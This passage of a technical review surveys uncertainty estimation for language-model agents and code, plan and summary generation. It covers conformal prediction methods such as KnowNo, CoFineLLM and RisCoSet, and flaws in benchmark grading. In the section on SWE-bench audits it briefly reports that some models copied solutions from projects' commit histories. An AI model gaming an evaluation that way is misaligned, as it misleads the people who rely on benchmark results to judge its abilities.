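In ALFWorld, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the model lowering its confidence in general, since it usually fails. A better test is whether high confidence identifies successful attempts. The agent succeeded in about 20 per cent of attempts overall, but among the most confident tenth of predictions from the first three steps, the success rate rose with training from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent.

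Hathidara also found that counting steps can be mistaken for good judgement. Before training, about 20 per cent of attempts succeeded, but only 6 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts went on much longer. A score that falls by a fixed amount with every step therefore ranks steps well without using any information about the task. Over complete attempts in ALFWorld, this score did at least as well as every trained version of the agent. Lin and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline using only the step number.

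Looking only at the first few steps removes most of this effect, but confidence could still be high because a task is easy. Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell these apart. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised the AUROC for such comparisons by 0.07 when measured over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when measured over the full attempt. The trained agent could help a user choose which tasks to delegate, but would be much less useful for deciding when to stop an attempt.

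### Does a plan have a probability of success?

One could object that none of these numbers is a property of the plan itself. Suppose a robot arm completes each Blocksworld action 95 per cent of the time, and a dropped block ends the attempt. The four-action plan then succeeds with probability 0.81 and GPT-4's six-action plan with probability 0.74. In a simulator where blocks are never dropped, both plans always succeed. If the arm could pick up dropped blocks, the probabilities would be somewhere in between.

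The objection is correct for probabilities of success. Kaddour and colleagues accept it in their definition, which refers to the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds, given particular information. Changing the model or its tools can change that probability even if the written plan stays the same, so a confidence score calibrated with one agent needs to be tested again with another.

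A checker's verdict on whether a plan is valid doesn't depend on how well an agent can carry it out. A plan that starts by picking up the orange block from under the yellow one breaks the rules of Blocksworld, however skilled the arm is. An agent might still reach the goal by departing from the plan, but the plan would still be invalid.

Probabilities can still be useful despite this objection, because a user can specify the conditions that matter. A delivery firm could record how often a model's routes work with its own drivers in ordinary traffic, and calibrate the confidence scores to those results. The scores would then estimate the chance of success in that firm's typical conditions, but a flood or a new fleet of lorries could make them wrong. The studies of agents described here provide little evidence about such changes, because they mostly used text simulations, software repositories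 and computer terminals, where the same action usually has the same result.

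## Sets of candidates with a statistical guarantee

A confidence score leaves the user to decide what score is high enough. In conformal prediction, the user instead chooses a tolerable error rate, and the method returns a set of candidates called a prediction set. Coverage is the proportion of these sets that contain at least one acceptable candidate. With an error rate of 15 per cent, coverage should be at least 85 per cent. Sets are larger when the model is less confident.

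### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a robot must choose its next action from four options, and a language model gives each option a probability. The developers first collect 99 earlier situations, called calibration cases, and mark the correct option in each. The method then has four steps:

1. Score each calibration case as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A score of 0.1 means the model strongly favoured the right action, and 0.9 means it nearly ruled it out.
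2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. With N cases and an error rate of ε, take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.85, so the 85th smallest.
4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at least one minus that score.

If the 85th smallest score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.28. When the four options have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, it keeps the first two and asks a person to choose. If one option had a probability of 0.80, the robot would keep only that one and act on it.

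This works because, if the new situation is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has an 85 per cent chance of being among the 85 smallest, and whenever it is, the correct option is in the set.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct options, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. A simpler rule would add options from most to least probable until their total passes 85 per cent. In the example it would keep three options, but its coverage would depend on the probabilities being accurate.

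### An average over similar cases

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent random draws from one source are exchangeable. If a robot is calibrated in offices and then moved to a hospital, the hospital cases are not exchangeable with the office cases, so the argument doesn't guarantee any level of coverage there.

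Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across tasks. A method with 85 per cent coverage overall could have 95 per cent coverage on the easiest three-quarters of tasks and 55 per cent on the rest.

Because the guarantee holds only on average, it also allows confident mistakes. Suppose that on one task in ten, the model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.99. These tasks have the highest scores, so they lie beyond the 85th position and don't affect the threshold. On each of them, the set contains only the wrong option, and the robot acts without asking. The guarantee still holds, because a failure rate of 10 per cent is within the permitted 15.

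The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Another 99 cases would give a slightly different threshold, and the true coverage of any one threshold usually lies between about 78 and 92 per cent. A developer who will calibrate only once can set a higher target to allow for an unrepresentative calibration set. With 400 cases, a target of about 89 per cent average coverage gives 99 per cent confidence that the true coverage is at least 85 per cent.

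### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought conformal prediction to planning with language models. Its system, KnowNo, is meant for instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

KnowNo turns the choice of next step into a multiple-choice question, because free text doesn't fit the method well: a step has many possible phrasings, and longer ones have lower probabilities. The model writes four different candidate steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers the question, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the probability of that option.

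If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain it. If the person answers correctly, the robot can fail to choose the right step only when that step is missing from the set. Coverage of 85 per cent therefore gives a success rate of at least 85 per cent, provided the robot can also carry out the step.

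#### Several acceptable steps

A robot asked to bring a soda may take either the Coke or the Sprite. KnowNo allows for this during calibration by scoring each case on the acceptable option with the highest probability. The sets then contain at least one acceptable option at the chosen rate.

The robot still asks whenever the set has two or more options, even if all of them are fine. If a model gave the driver's coast road a probability of 0.5 and the ring road 0.4, both would pass the threshold of 0.28 and the system would ask an unnecessary question.

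#### Whole tasks

A guarantee for each step is too weak for a long task, because the risk of error accumulates. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next.

KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. If those probabilities are 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 in a three-step task, the task's score is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. The system derives a probability threshold from the calibration scores and applies it at every step. When the lowest probability in the correct sequence passes the threshold, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the complete task. However, the system asks more questions, because a longer task is more likely to include a low-probability step, which lowers the threshold.

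When several sequences are acceptable, the proof also requires the person to pick the acceptable option that the model ranked highest. Another choice might be just as good but could lead to situations unlike those in the calibration set.

#### Success and help rates

The two main tests used Google's PaLM 2 model, now several generations old. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a person's partly stated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot did single-step kitchen tasks.

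| | Toy food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan, without help | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plan, with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed, with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Decisions on which the robot asked | 58% | 67% |

The plans met both targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and not its execution, so a task can still fail if the robot chooses the right action but drops a bowl. When the rule that adds up probabilities was tuned to produce equally good plans, the robots asked for help on 72 per cent of decisions with the toy food and 81 per cent in the kitchen.

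Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without running them on the robot. The model was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. The plans still met the target, at 87 per cent, but the share of decisions that needed help rose to 86 per cent. Labelling 400 calibration examples for a multi-step task took about four hours.

### Fewer questions

Two later systems keep KnowNo's recipe and try to reduce how often a person has to step in.

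*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams of robots. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹, too many to list in a multiple-choice question. In the paper's planner, S-ATLAS, the robots therefore choose one after another, each taking the earlier choices as given. A mission becomes one long sequence of 28-way decisions, and calibration again uses the worst decision in the sequence.

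On 110 simulated household missions with one to fifteen robots, GPT-3.5 produced correct plans 94.6 per cent of the time at a 90 per cent target and needed help on 4.4 per cent of decisions. At a 95 per cent target, these figures rose to 96.6 and 8.1 per cent. Two weaker models, Llama 3 8B and the older Llama 2 7B, also met the 90 per cent target but needed help more often, on 8.9 and 25 per cent of decisions respectively. In a separate test with two robots, Llama 3 needed help on 8 per cent of decisions when it chose actions one at a time and 30 per cent when it chose them jointly.

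These rates are per decision, and a mission contains many. If a mission has 30 decisions and questions arise independently, a help rate of 4.4 per cent means about three missions in four include at least one question.

S-ATLAS can also try to avoid asking a question by having the robots choose again in a different order. In two of five missions, this left each robot with a single option. The paper argues that the guarantee still holds because the order can vary in the calibration missions too. But the argument doesn't clearly cover picking an order because it produced small sets, which differs from drawing one at random. The main tests didn't use this feature.

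#### Training for smaller sets

The other approach changes the model. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, added a penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards a high probability for the correct action. With δ for the threshold and p_rival for the highest probability among the wrong actions, the penalty for one decision is:

penalty = max(p_rival − δ, 0), if the correct action is in the set, and 0 otherwise

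Suppose the threshold is 0.28, the correct action has a probability of 0.45, and its closest rival has 0.40. Both are in the set, so the penalty is 0.12, and training pushes the rival's probability down. If the correct action has a probability of only 0.20, there is no penalty, and ordinary training first has to raise that probability. In practice, the method replaces the sharp condition with a smooth one so that training can adjust to it, and periodically recalculates the threshold as the model changes.

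The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to move objects around a simulated grid. The table compares it with the same model after ordinary training:

| Target | Decisions with help, ordinary | Decisions with help, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, ordinary | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76% | 92% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41% | 50% |
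| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38% | 38% |

The benefit almost vanishes at the strictest target, where a user would most want fewer questions. At the 95 per cent target, both versions produced correct plans for 98.7 per cent of missions. This was more than the target required, so some of the remaining questions were probably unnecessary.

The penalty also lowered the help rate from 11.7 to 6 per cent in 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different grid. Observed coverage stayed above 95 per cent, but it was not guaranteed because exchangeability no longer held.

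### Programs with holes

A list of options works for a robot's next step, but a request for a program has far too many possible answers to list. A partial program represents a whole set of them at once. In the earlier age check, the model wrote `return age > 18` instead of `return age >= 18`. Deleting the doubtful operator leaves `return age __ 18`, and the prediction set is every program made by filling the blank, including the correct one.

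The deletions follow the program's syntax tree, in which a function contains statements, statements contain expressions, and so on down to single names and operators. Deleting a node also deletes everything beneath it. The tree with nothing deleted represents only the program the model wrote, and the empty tree represents every possible program.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, trace the use of partial programs as prediction sets to Khakhar, Mell and Bastani in 2023. The 2023 method produces PAC ("probably approximately correct") sets. With high probability over the choice of calibration set, these sets contain the correct program for at least the chosen share of tasks.

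Xu and colleagues criticise the earlier method for accepting only one program per task as correct. If the reference solution finds a median by sorting and the model correctly finds it without sorting, the method has to delete most of the model's program before the rest can be completed to match the reference. Their system, RisCoSet, samples 20 more programs for each calibration task, runs them on tests and counts every program that passes as correct.

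The other weakness is that the sets must be nested, so a less cautious setting can restore code that a more cautious one deleted but can't delete code that it kept. Suppose a program has two parts, A with five nodes and a total uncertainty of 1.0, and B with three nodes and a total of 0.5, where uncertainty is the sum of −ln p over a part's nodes. With an uncertainty budget of 0.5, only B fits. With a budget of 1.0, the best choice is to delete B and keep A, which has more nodes. A nested method can't do this because it must still keep B. RisCoSet has no such restriction and always keeps as many nodes as the budget allows.

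#### Learn Then Test

Without nested sets, RisCoSet needs another way to choose the budget. It uses Learn Then Test, a general procedure that treats each possible setting as a hypothesis to check:

1. Prune every calibration program to fit a given budget.
2. Count the misses, meaning the tasks for which no known correct program completes the pruned one.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true miss rate is above the user's tolerance.
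4. Among the budgets for which the test rejects that hypothesis, choose the largest, which deletes the least code.

For n calibration tasks and a tolerance of α, the p-value is:

p = e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ number of misses)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and Bin(n, α) is the number of misses in n tasks if each task independently has a probability α of a miss. Suppose a budget leads to 8 misses in 100 tasks and the tolerance is 20 per cent. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the probability of 8 or fewer misses would be 0.00086. Multiplying by e gives 0.0023. This is well below the 10 per cent risk of the guarantee failing that Xu and colleagues accept, so the budget passes.

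The factor e makes the test stricter than necessary. It comes from an inequality that also covers losses between 0 and 1. Here each task is either a hit or a miss, so the binomial probability is already a valid p-value. In this example, a budget can pass with at most 12 misses with the factor and 14 without it. Removing the factor would let the method keep a little more code with the same guarantee.

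Testing many budgets makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. The version used in the main experiments starts with small budgets, which delete nearly everything and are almost sure to be safe, and raises the budget until a test fails.

#### Less code removed

Xu and colleagues tested three open models with 32 to 70 billion parameters on HumanEval, MBPP and the introductory APPS problems. They split each dataset in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this 100 times. Average coverage was above the target in every setting.

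At a tolerance of 15 per cent, RisCoSet reduced code deletion by 24.5 per cent on MBPP and 20.3 per cent on APPS, compared with the better of two existing methods, the PAC sets and a greedy variant. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. Accepting several correct programs accounts for part of the gain, since sampling only one extra program per task led to more deletions. Most of the benefit came from the first five samples.

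By default, RisCoSet may delete only one branch of the tree, leaving a single hole. If two errors are far apart, the hole must be big enough to contain both, along with any correct code in the same branch. On MBPP, however, allowing more holes led to more code being deleted. The researchers suspect that scattered holes tend to miss the real errors when a model's probabilities are inaccurate.

### Guarantees for summaries

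Claim-level scores miss what a summary leaves out. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, address omissions directly. Their method builds a summary by keeping sentences from the source. The user chooses an error rate α and a share β of the important sentences, and the guarantee is:

P(the summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

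The method needs an importance score for every sentence, which can come from a language model or from the sentence's similarity to the rest of the document. Suppose the four sentences in the water company's notice score 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, in order, and a reader has marked the last two, about the E. coli and boiling the water, as important. To keep both, the threshold can be at most 0.7, so 0.7 is this document's calibration score. If the reader needed only half of the important sentences, the calibration score would be 0.9.

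The threshold comes from the low end of the calibration scores, rather than the high end as it did for the robot, because a high score here means that more of the document can safely be dropped. With 99 calibration documents and an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 10th smallest calibration score. If the threshold is 0.35, a summary of the water notice drops the sentence about Monday's tests and keeps the other three.

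Kuwahara and colleagues used datasets that included news stories, earnings calls and conversations between doctors and patients, with 100 calibration documents for each dataset. They report that coverage matched the theory. Whoever labels the calibration documents decides which sentences count as important, so a doctor and a hospital administrator could get different summaries of the same notes. For the medical conversations, GPT-4o mini labelled the important sentences, so the guarantee there concerns agreement with the model's labels, not a doctor's.

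Sentences extracted from a source may not read smoothly, so the researchers also instructed a language model to rewrite them while preserving all the information. The guarantee does not cover the rewritten text, because rewriting can drop or alter a fact.

#### Removing false claims

An earlier method, conformal factuality, gives the opposite protection. It splits a generated answer into claims, scores each for how likely it is to be true and deletes those below a threshold. It sets the threshold from calibration answers, using the highest score given to a false claim in each. If an answer has claims scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the one at 0.8 is false, removing it takes a threshold above 0.8, which also deletes the claim at 0.6 even if it is true. Over all answers, the proportion left with no false claims meets the chosen rate.

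This makes a summary more faithful but less complete. Keeping more source sentences protects completeness but makes the summary longer. A guarantee of faithfulness does not imply a guarantee of completeness, or vice versa.

Xu and colleagues group *Conformal Language Modeling*, by Quach and colleagues, with methods that look for the sound parts of an output. They say these methods assume that the parts are nearly independent, which may be reasonable for sentences but not for code, where one line depends on another. Another approach returns several complete responses, at least one of which is probably good. For a summary, the reader still has to do the hard part of comparing the candidates with the source to find a good one.

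#### Making a claim less specific

Deleting a doubtful claim can remove something the reader needs. If a model is unsure of the day in "Residents must boil their water until Friday", deleting the claim removes the whole warning. Selective abstraction instead makes the claim less specific, for example by changing it to "Residents must boil their water for several days". The vaguer claim is true whether the correct day is Friday or Sunday.

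Making claims vaguer lowers the risk of error but doesn't by itself guarantee a particular error rate. A guarantee would require calibration, which means using graded texts that are exchangeable with the new ones to choose the point at which claims become vaguer. Even then, a claim such as "The company has issued some advice" would almost certainly be true but would barely help a resident of Mill Lane.

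### Sets too large or too empty to use

A coverage figure is no evidence that a system is useful, because every method in this family can reach perfect coverage with useless output. A robot can offer all its options, a code generator can return a partial program with all its code removed, and a summarizer can repeat its source.

Before training, the Gemma model used for CoFineLLM gave high probabilities to wrong actions, so calibration put all six possible actions in every set to meet the 95 per cent target. Coverage and the help rate were both 100 per cent. Having too few calibration cases also puts every option in the set. A 95 per cent target needs at least 19 cases. With 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so only the full list of options meets the guarantee.

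The results for code are the most discouraging. With a tolerance of 10 per cent on MBPP, RisCoSet deleted 82.3 per cent of the nodes on average, which would leave about nine nodes in a 50-node program. Two methods that test budgets more cautiously deleted 87 to 88 per cent. Longer programs tend to lose more because they usually have more total uncertainty and the budget is the same for every program.

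Another experiment shows how the amount of deleted code depends on coverage. To save time, Xu and colleagues accepted some calibration programs as correct without testing them. This put errors in the labels and weakened the guarantee:

| Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Code deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% |

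The programs in the last row are nearly intact, so 66.5 per cent is probably close to the share that were correct before any code was deleted. Raising coverage by 22 percentage points from that level meant deleting almost three-quarters of the code. A developer who wants 90 per cent coverage gets little more than an outline, and might do better to run the original program on some tests.

How much a summary can leave out depends on the share of important sentences in the document. In the medical conversations, 81 per cent of the sentences counted as important, so even a perfect method that kept them all could remove only the other 19 per cent. In the earnings calls and news stories, about 10 per cent were important, so a summary could be much shorter and still have high coverage.

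For robots, the relevant comparison is with asking at random. The kitchen robot chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without help. Suppose it had asked a reliable person on a random 67 per cent of tasks, the same share as KnowNo, and acted alone on the rest. Its success rate would have been:

0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 0.87

KnowNo's success rate was also 87 per cent, so in this test choosing when to ask brought no visible gain in success over asking at random. But when KnowNo asked, the person chose from about 2.8 options on average instead of five. Some of its failures would also have been cases where the person stopped the robot, which is safer than a wrong action. Many robots would need to ask much less often than this one to be worth having.

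The objection is weaker against comparisons at equal coverage. CoFineLLM and ordinary training both produced correct plans for 98.7 per cent of missions, so CoFineLLM's reduction in questions, from 12.7 to 9.7 per cent of decisions, is a real but modest improvement.

Large sets can also be a sign of mistakes that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them in every sample. If such mistakes are more common than the chosen error rate allows, conformal calibration lowers the threshold and the sets grow. The untrained Gemma model was useless as a planner, and its help rate of 100 per cent showed this before anyone relied on it.

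## How uncertainty scores are tested, and how the tests mislead

Most studies test an uncertainty score by measuring how well it predicts whether an output is labeled "good" or "bad", usually with AUROC. The result depends on the labels and the choice of problems as well as the score.

Much of the evidence also comes from question answering. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, listed the tests used in 14 papers. Eleven papers used question answering, one of them alongside summaries. None used code or plans, and only two relied on human labels.

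### Wrong labels

Random errors in the labels make a good score look worse. Suppose half of the outputs are good, and a grader gives the wrong label to a random share p of them. If A is the true AUROC, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that:

observed AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Both labels are right in 81 per cent of the pairs that AUROC compares, and the score orders 80 per cent of these correctly. In another 18 per cent, one label is wrong, so the two outputs are of the same quality and the score has a 50 per cent chance of appearing correct. Both labels are wrong in the remaining 1 per cent, so the score appears correct only in the 20 per cent of these pairs that it orders wrongly.

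The same error rate lowers the measured AUROC more when the model is usually right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that covers this case. If 90 of 100 outputs are good, a 10 per cent error rate labels 9 good outputs and 9 bad ones as "bad". Half of the outputs labelled "bad" are then good, and the true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65.

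Random grading errors affect all scores alike, so a large enough test should still put the scores in the right order. Errors that correlate with a score are worse because they can make that score look better than it is. Suppose a score ranks six programs, from highest to lowest confidence, as good, bad, good, bad, good, bad. Its AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. If the grader wrongly passes the bad program ranked highest, the AUROC rises to 7/8, or 0.88. If the grader wrongly passes the one ranked lowest instead, the AUROC falls to 3/8, or 0.38.

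Such errors are likely when the grader and the score miss the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one language model both to grade answers and to measure uncertainty. The same problem can occur with code even when the grader isn't a language model. If a benchmark's tests and a model's self-written tests both leave out the empty list, a program that crashes on an empty list gets a passing grade and a high confidence score.

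### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Grading code by running it can still be unreliable, because the tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Barkan and colleagues used to study agents' predictions of their own success. The benchmark contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects. A solution must pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking anything that worked.

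OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 did not reliably solve. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark.

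In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For one issue in the tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features the description left out. For example, one task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

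The audit also found that every frontier model tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which means it had seen them in training. This could distort tests of uncertainty too, because a memorised fix is likely both to have high token probabilities and to pass. Token probabilities may therefore predict success better on the benchmark than on new code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for inspection. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent). Engineers working separately found 249 (34.1 per cent). Some tests were too strict, but the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark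 was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. According to the news site The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Tests that reject some good fixes but never accept bad ones also make a score look less useful than it is. If a third of the rejected fixes were actually good, and these wrongful rejections were unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.70.

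Faulty tests probably don't explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro. Suppose 30 per cent of their tasks were broken and the tests rejected a correct fix on every one. The true success rates would then be 65 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 52 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 57 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates the models predicted after doing the work were still higher, at 73, 77 and 61 per cent, though Claude's gap would shrink to four points.

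### When length affects both the score and the grade

A grader can also make errors that favour particular uncertainty methods. For example, ROUGE-L, the word-overlap metric from the summary benchmarks, usually combines the fraction of the answer that appears in the reference with the fraction of the reference that appears in the answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the common cutoff of 0.5, the longer answer counts as wrong.

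The longer answer is right, but its length lowers both its sequence probability and its grade, so the uncertainty score appears to have caught an error.

Santilli and colleagues measured this effect with eight uncertainty methods, seven ways of grading answers, four models of about seven billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. They included two baselines that only count the tokens or characters in an answer. These baselines were competitive with the real uncertainty methods when grades were based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when a language model or AlignScore did the grading.

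Four people rated each of 450 answers to check which automatic grades to trust. The language model grader and AlignScore agreed best with the human raters. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores the length of the answer came next, but it would give full marks to "Canberra or Sydney" when the correct answer is "Canberra". The models that wrote the answers were told to use a complete sentence, which probably made the length effect larger than it would be for one-word answers.

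Length can also be a real sign of error, perhaps because a model writes more when it lacks the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues graded answers with several language models and still found answer length among the three best methods in 31 per cent of their question-answering comparisons. Tests should therefore require a new uncertainty method to beat a token count.

Santilli and colleagues studied only question answering, but they cite earlier work showing that length also biases the metrics used for summaries, so the same false agreement is likely there. Length also affects the summaries themselves, because a longer one has more room for both key facts and mistakes. Unit tests do not respond directly to a program's length, but hard problems often need longer programs, so length could predict failure even with perfect tests. Hathidara found that the number of steps can play the same role for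 agents.

### Graders that disagree

Different graders can also put uncertainty methods in a different order, as with the summary metrics that He and colleagues compared. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how far a researcher could exploit this on factual questions. For each method, they chose the grader that made it look best, and compared the result with an average over several language-model judges. The table shows how often some of the methods ranked in the top three:

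| Method | Average of several judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how widely used software scores short answers. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and the standard code returns zero when either text has only one word. The answer "Canberra" therefore scores zero even when the reference is also "Canberra". BLEU, another overlap metric, has the same problem with answers shorter than four words.

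Language-model judges are more reliable, but their verdicts still vary with the model, the prompt and the random draw. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, which gives a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that.

As a first remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating the AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and adding judges beyond ten helped little. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40. Averaging reduces random variation but cannot remove a bias that all the judges share.

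Uncertainty scores can also be tested on tasks that software can check exactly. One such task is COLLIE, in which a model must write text that satisfies stated constraints. Many different texts can satisfy them, and an acceptable one may share nothing with the reference text. When language models judged the outputs instead, only the largest judges, given a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking from the exact check. A judge that compares a summary or a plan with a single reference may fail in the same way.

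Uncertainty scores can also be tested without grading outputs. Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled more and more of the words in a passage and checked whether the uncertainty score for a question about the passage rose. This shows whether a score responds to damaged input, but a score that passes could still fail to detect a wrong operator in a program written for a clear request.

Finally, the researchers combined their results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each comparison of two methods on one model and dataset counts as a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A method that leads another by 400 points should win about ten of every eleven games between them. The overall rating doesn't show the large differences between tasks. Correcting for length made results worse almost everywhere except on the shuffled passages, and no method was best for every task.

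### Telling hard problems from bad outputs

Even with perfect labels, a high AUROC can mean less than it seems to. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one. Score A depends only on the problem, while score B always ranks the good programs for a problem above the bad ones:

| Programs | Number | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, good | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
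| Easy problem, bad | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Hard problem, good | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hard problem, bad | 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **AUROC, all programs pooled** | | **0.90** | **0.19** |
| **AUROC within each problem** | | **0.50** | **1.00** |

Score A looks excellent in the usual test, but it can't help a developer choose between two programs for the same problem. Because it is perfectly calibrated, a calibration test would not reveal this weakness either. Score B looks worse than guessing, yet a developer who used it to choose would get a good program every time.

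The better score depends on the use. Score A would help a team decide which requests to give to a programmer, while score B would help a system choose which of several programs to return. Semantic entropy, functional entropy and agreement between plans all behave like score A. They assign the same value to every output for the same prompt, so their AUROC within a problem is 0.5 by definition.

Testing a score within problems requires several outputs per problem, and only problems with both good and bad outputs count. If a model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, ten attempts will include a failure in only about 40 per cent of cases. The test therefore uses mostly problems that the model sometimes solves, and it may need many samples to find enough of them.

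### Tasks with one long correct answer

A score may correctly rank one long output as riskier than another without locating the error in either. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark that measures this without unreliable labels. Software computes each task's single long answer in advance, and the grader compares the model's answer with it item by item.

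The main results cover more than 50 models on six tasks, including matrix multiplication, logical deduction and listing all the words of a given kind in a passage. The tasks have 1,748 problems and almost 55,000 items. An item might be one number in a matrix, and a line might be one row. When all outputs were pooled, confidence scores separated correct from incorrect lines significantly better than they separated correct from incorrect items. Within a single output, the AUROC for items was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so confidence was often little help in finding the mistake.

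Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate, but it made their confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On average, accuracy rose by 78 per cent and calibration error fell by 61 per cent in relative terms, while the AUROC, which measures this separation, fell by 23 per cent. Calibration improved because accuracy rose. The separation may have worsened because the scores used only the final answer, and a model that has already worked out a wrong result may copy it into that answer with high confidence.

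The study's calibration and ranking results each use the rescaling that works best for that measure, so a single version of a score may not achieve both. The rescaling that works best for calibration groups scores into bins, which makes the ranking worse.

Exact labels also depend on a grading rule, which can mark correct parts of an answer wrong. One task is to swap A with T and C with G in a DNA sequence, so the correct answer for ACGGT is TGCCA. If the model skips the first letter and writes GCCA, a position-by-position comparison marks only one of the four letters correct, although the model converted all four correctly. Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the sequences before comparing them, which changed the results on some tasks.

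SALT's larger drawback is that it goes back to questions with a single right answer. Its code task asks for the output of a given program, so the model never has to write one. An additional maze task accepts only the shortest path, and each maze has just one, which leaves out cases like the driver's two good roads. No task involves a summary. SALT therefore can't be used to check whether a method wrongly treats harmless variety as doubt.

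### Comparing models with people

Another approach is to allow for many good answers and measure how much variety is normal. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) uses human responses as a standard.

One study collected several human responses to each input and ten samples from a model. It then measured the average distance between pairs of human responses and between pairs of model samples, comparing words, grammar and meaning separately. If the model's average is higher than the human average, the model varies too much for that input, and if it is lower, the model varies too little. The study also measured distances between model samples and human responses, because a model's samples could vary by the right amount but be about the wrong things.

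The models varied too little in translation and text simplification, and too much in stories and dialogue. In one case, ten translators put "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten model samples used the same wording. The models, including GPT-2, are now very old, so the method matters more than these results.

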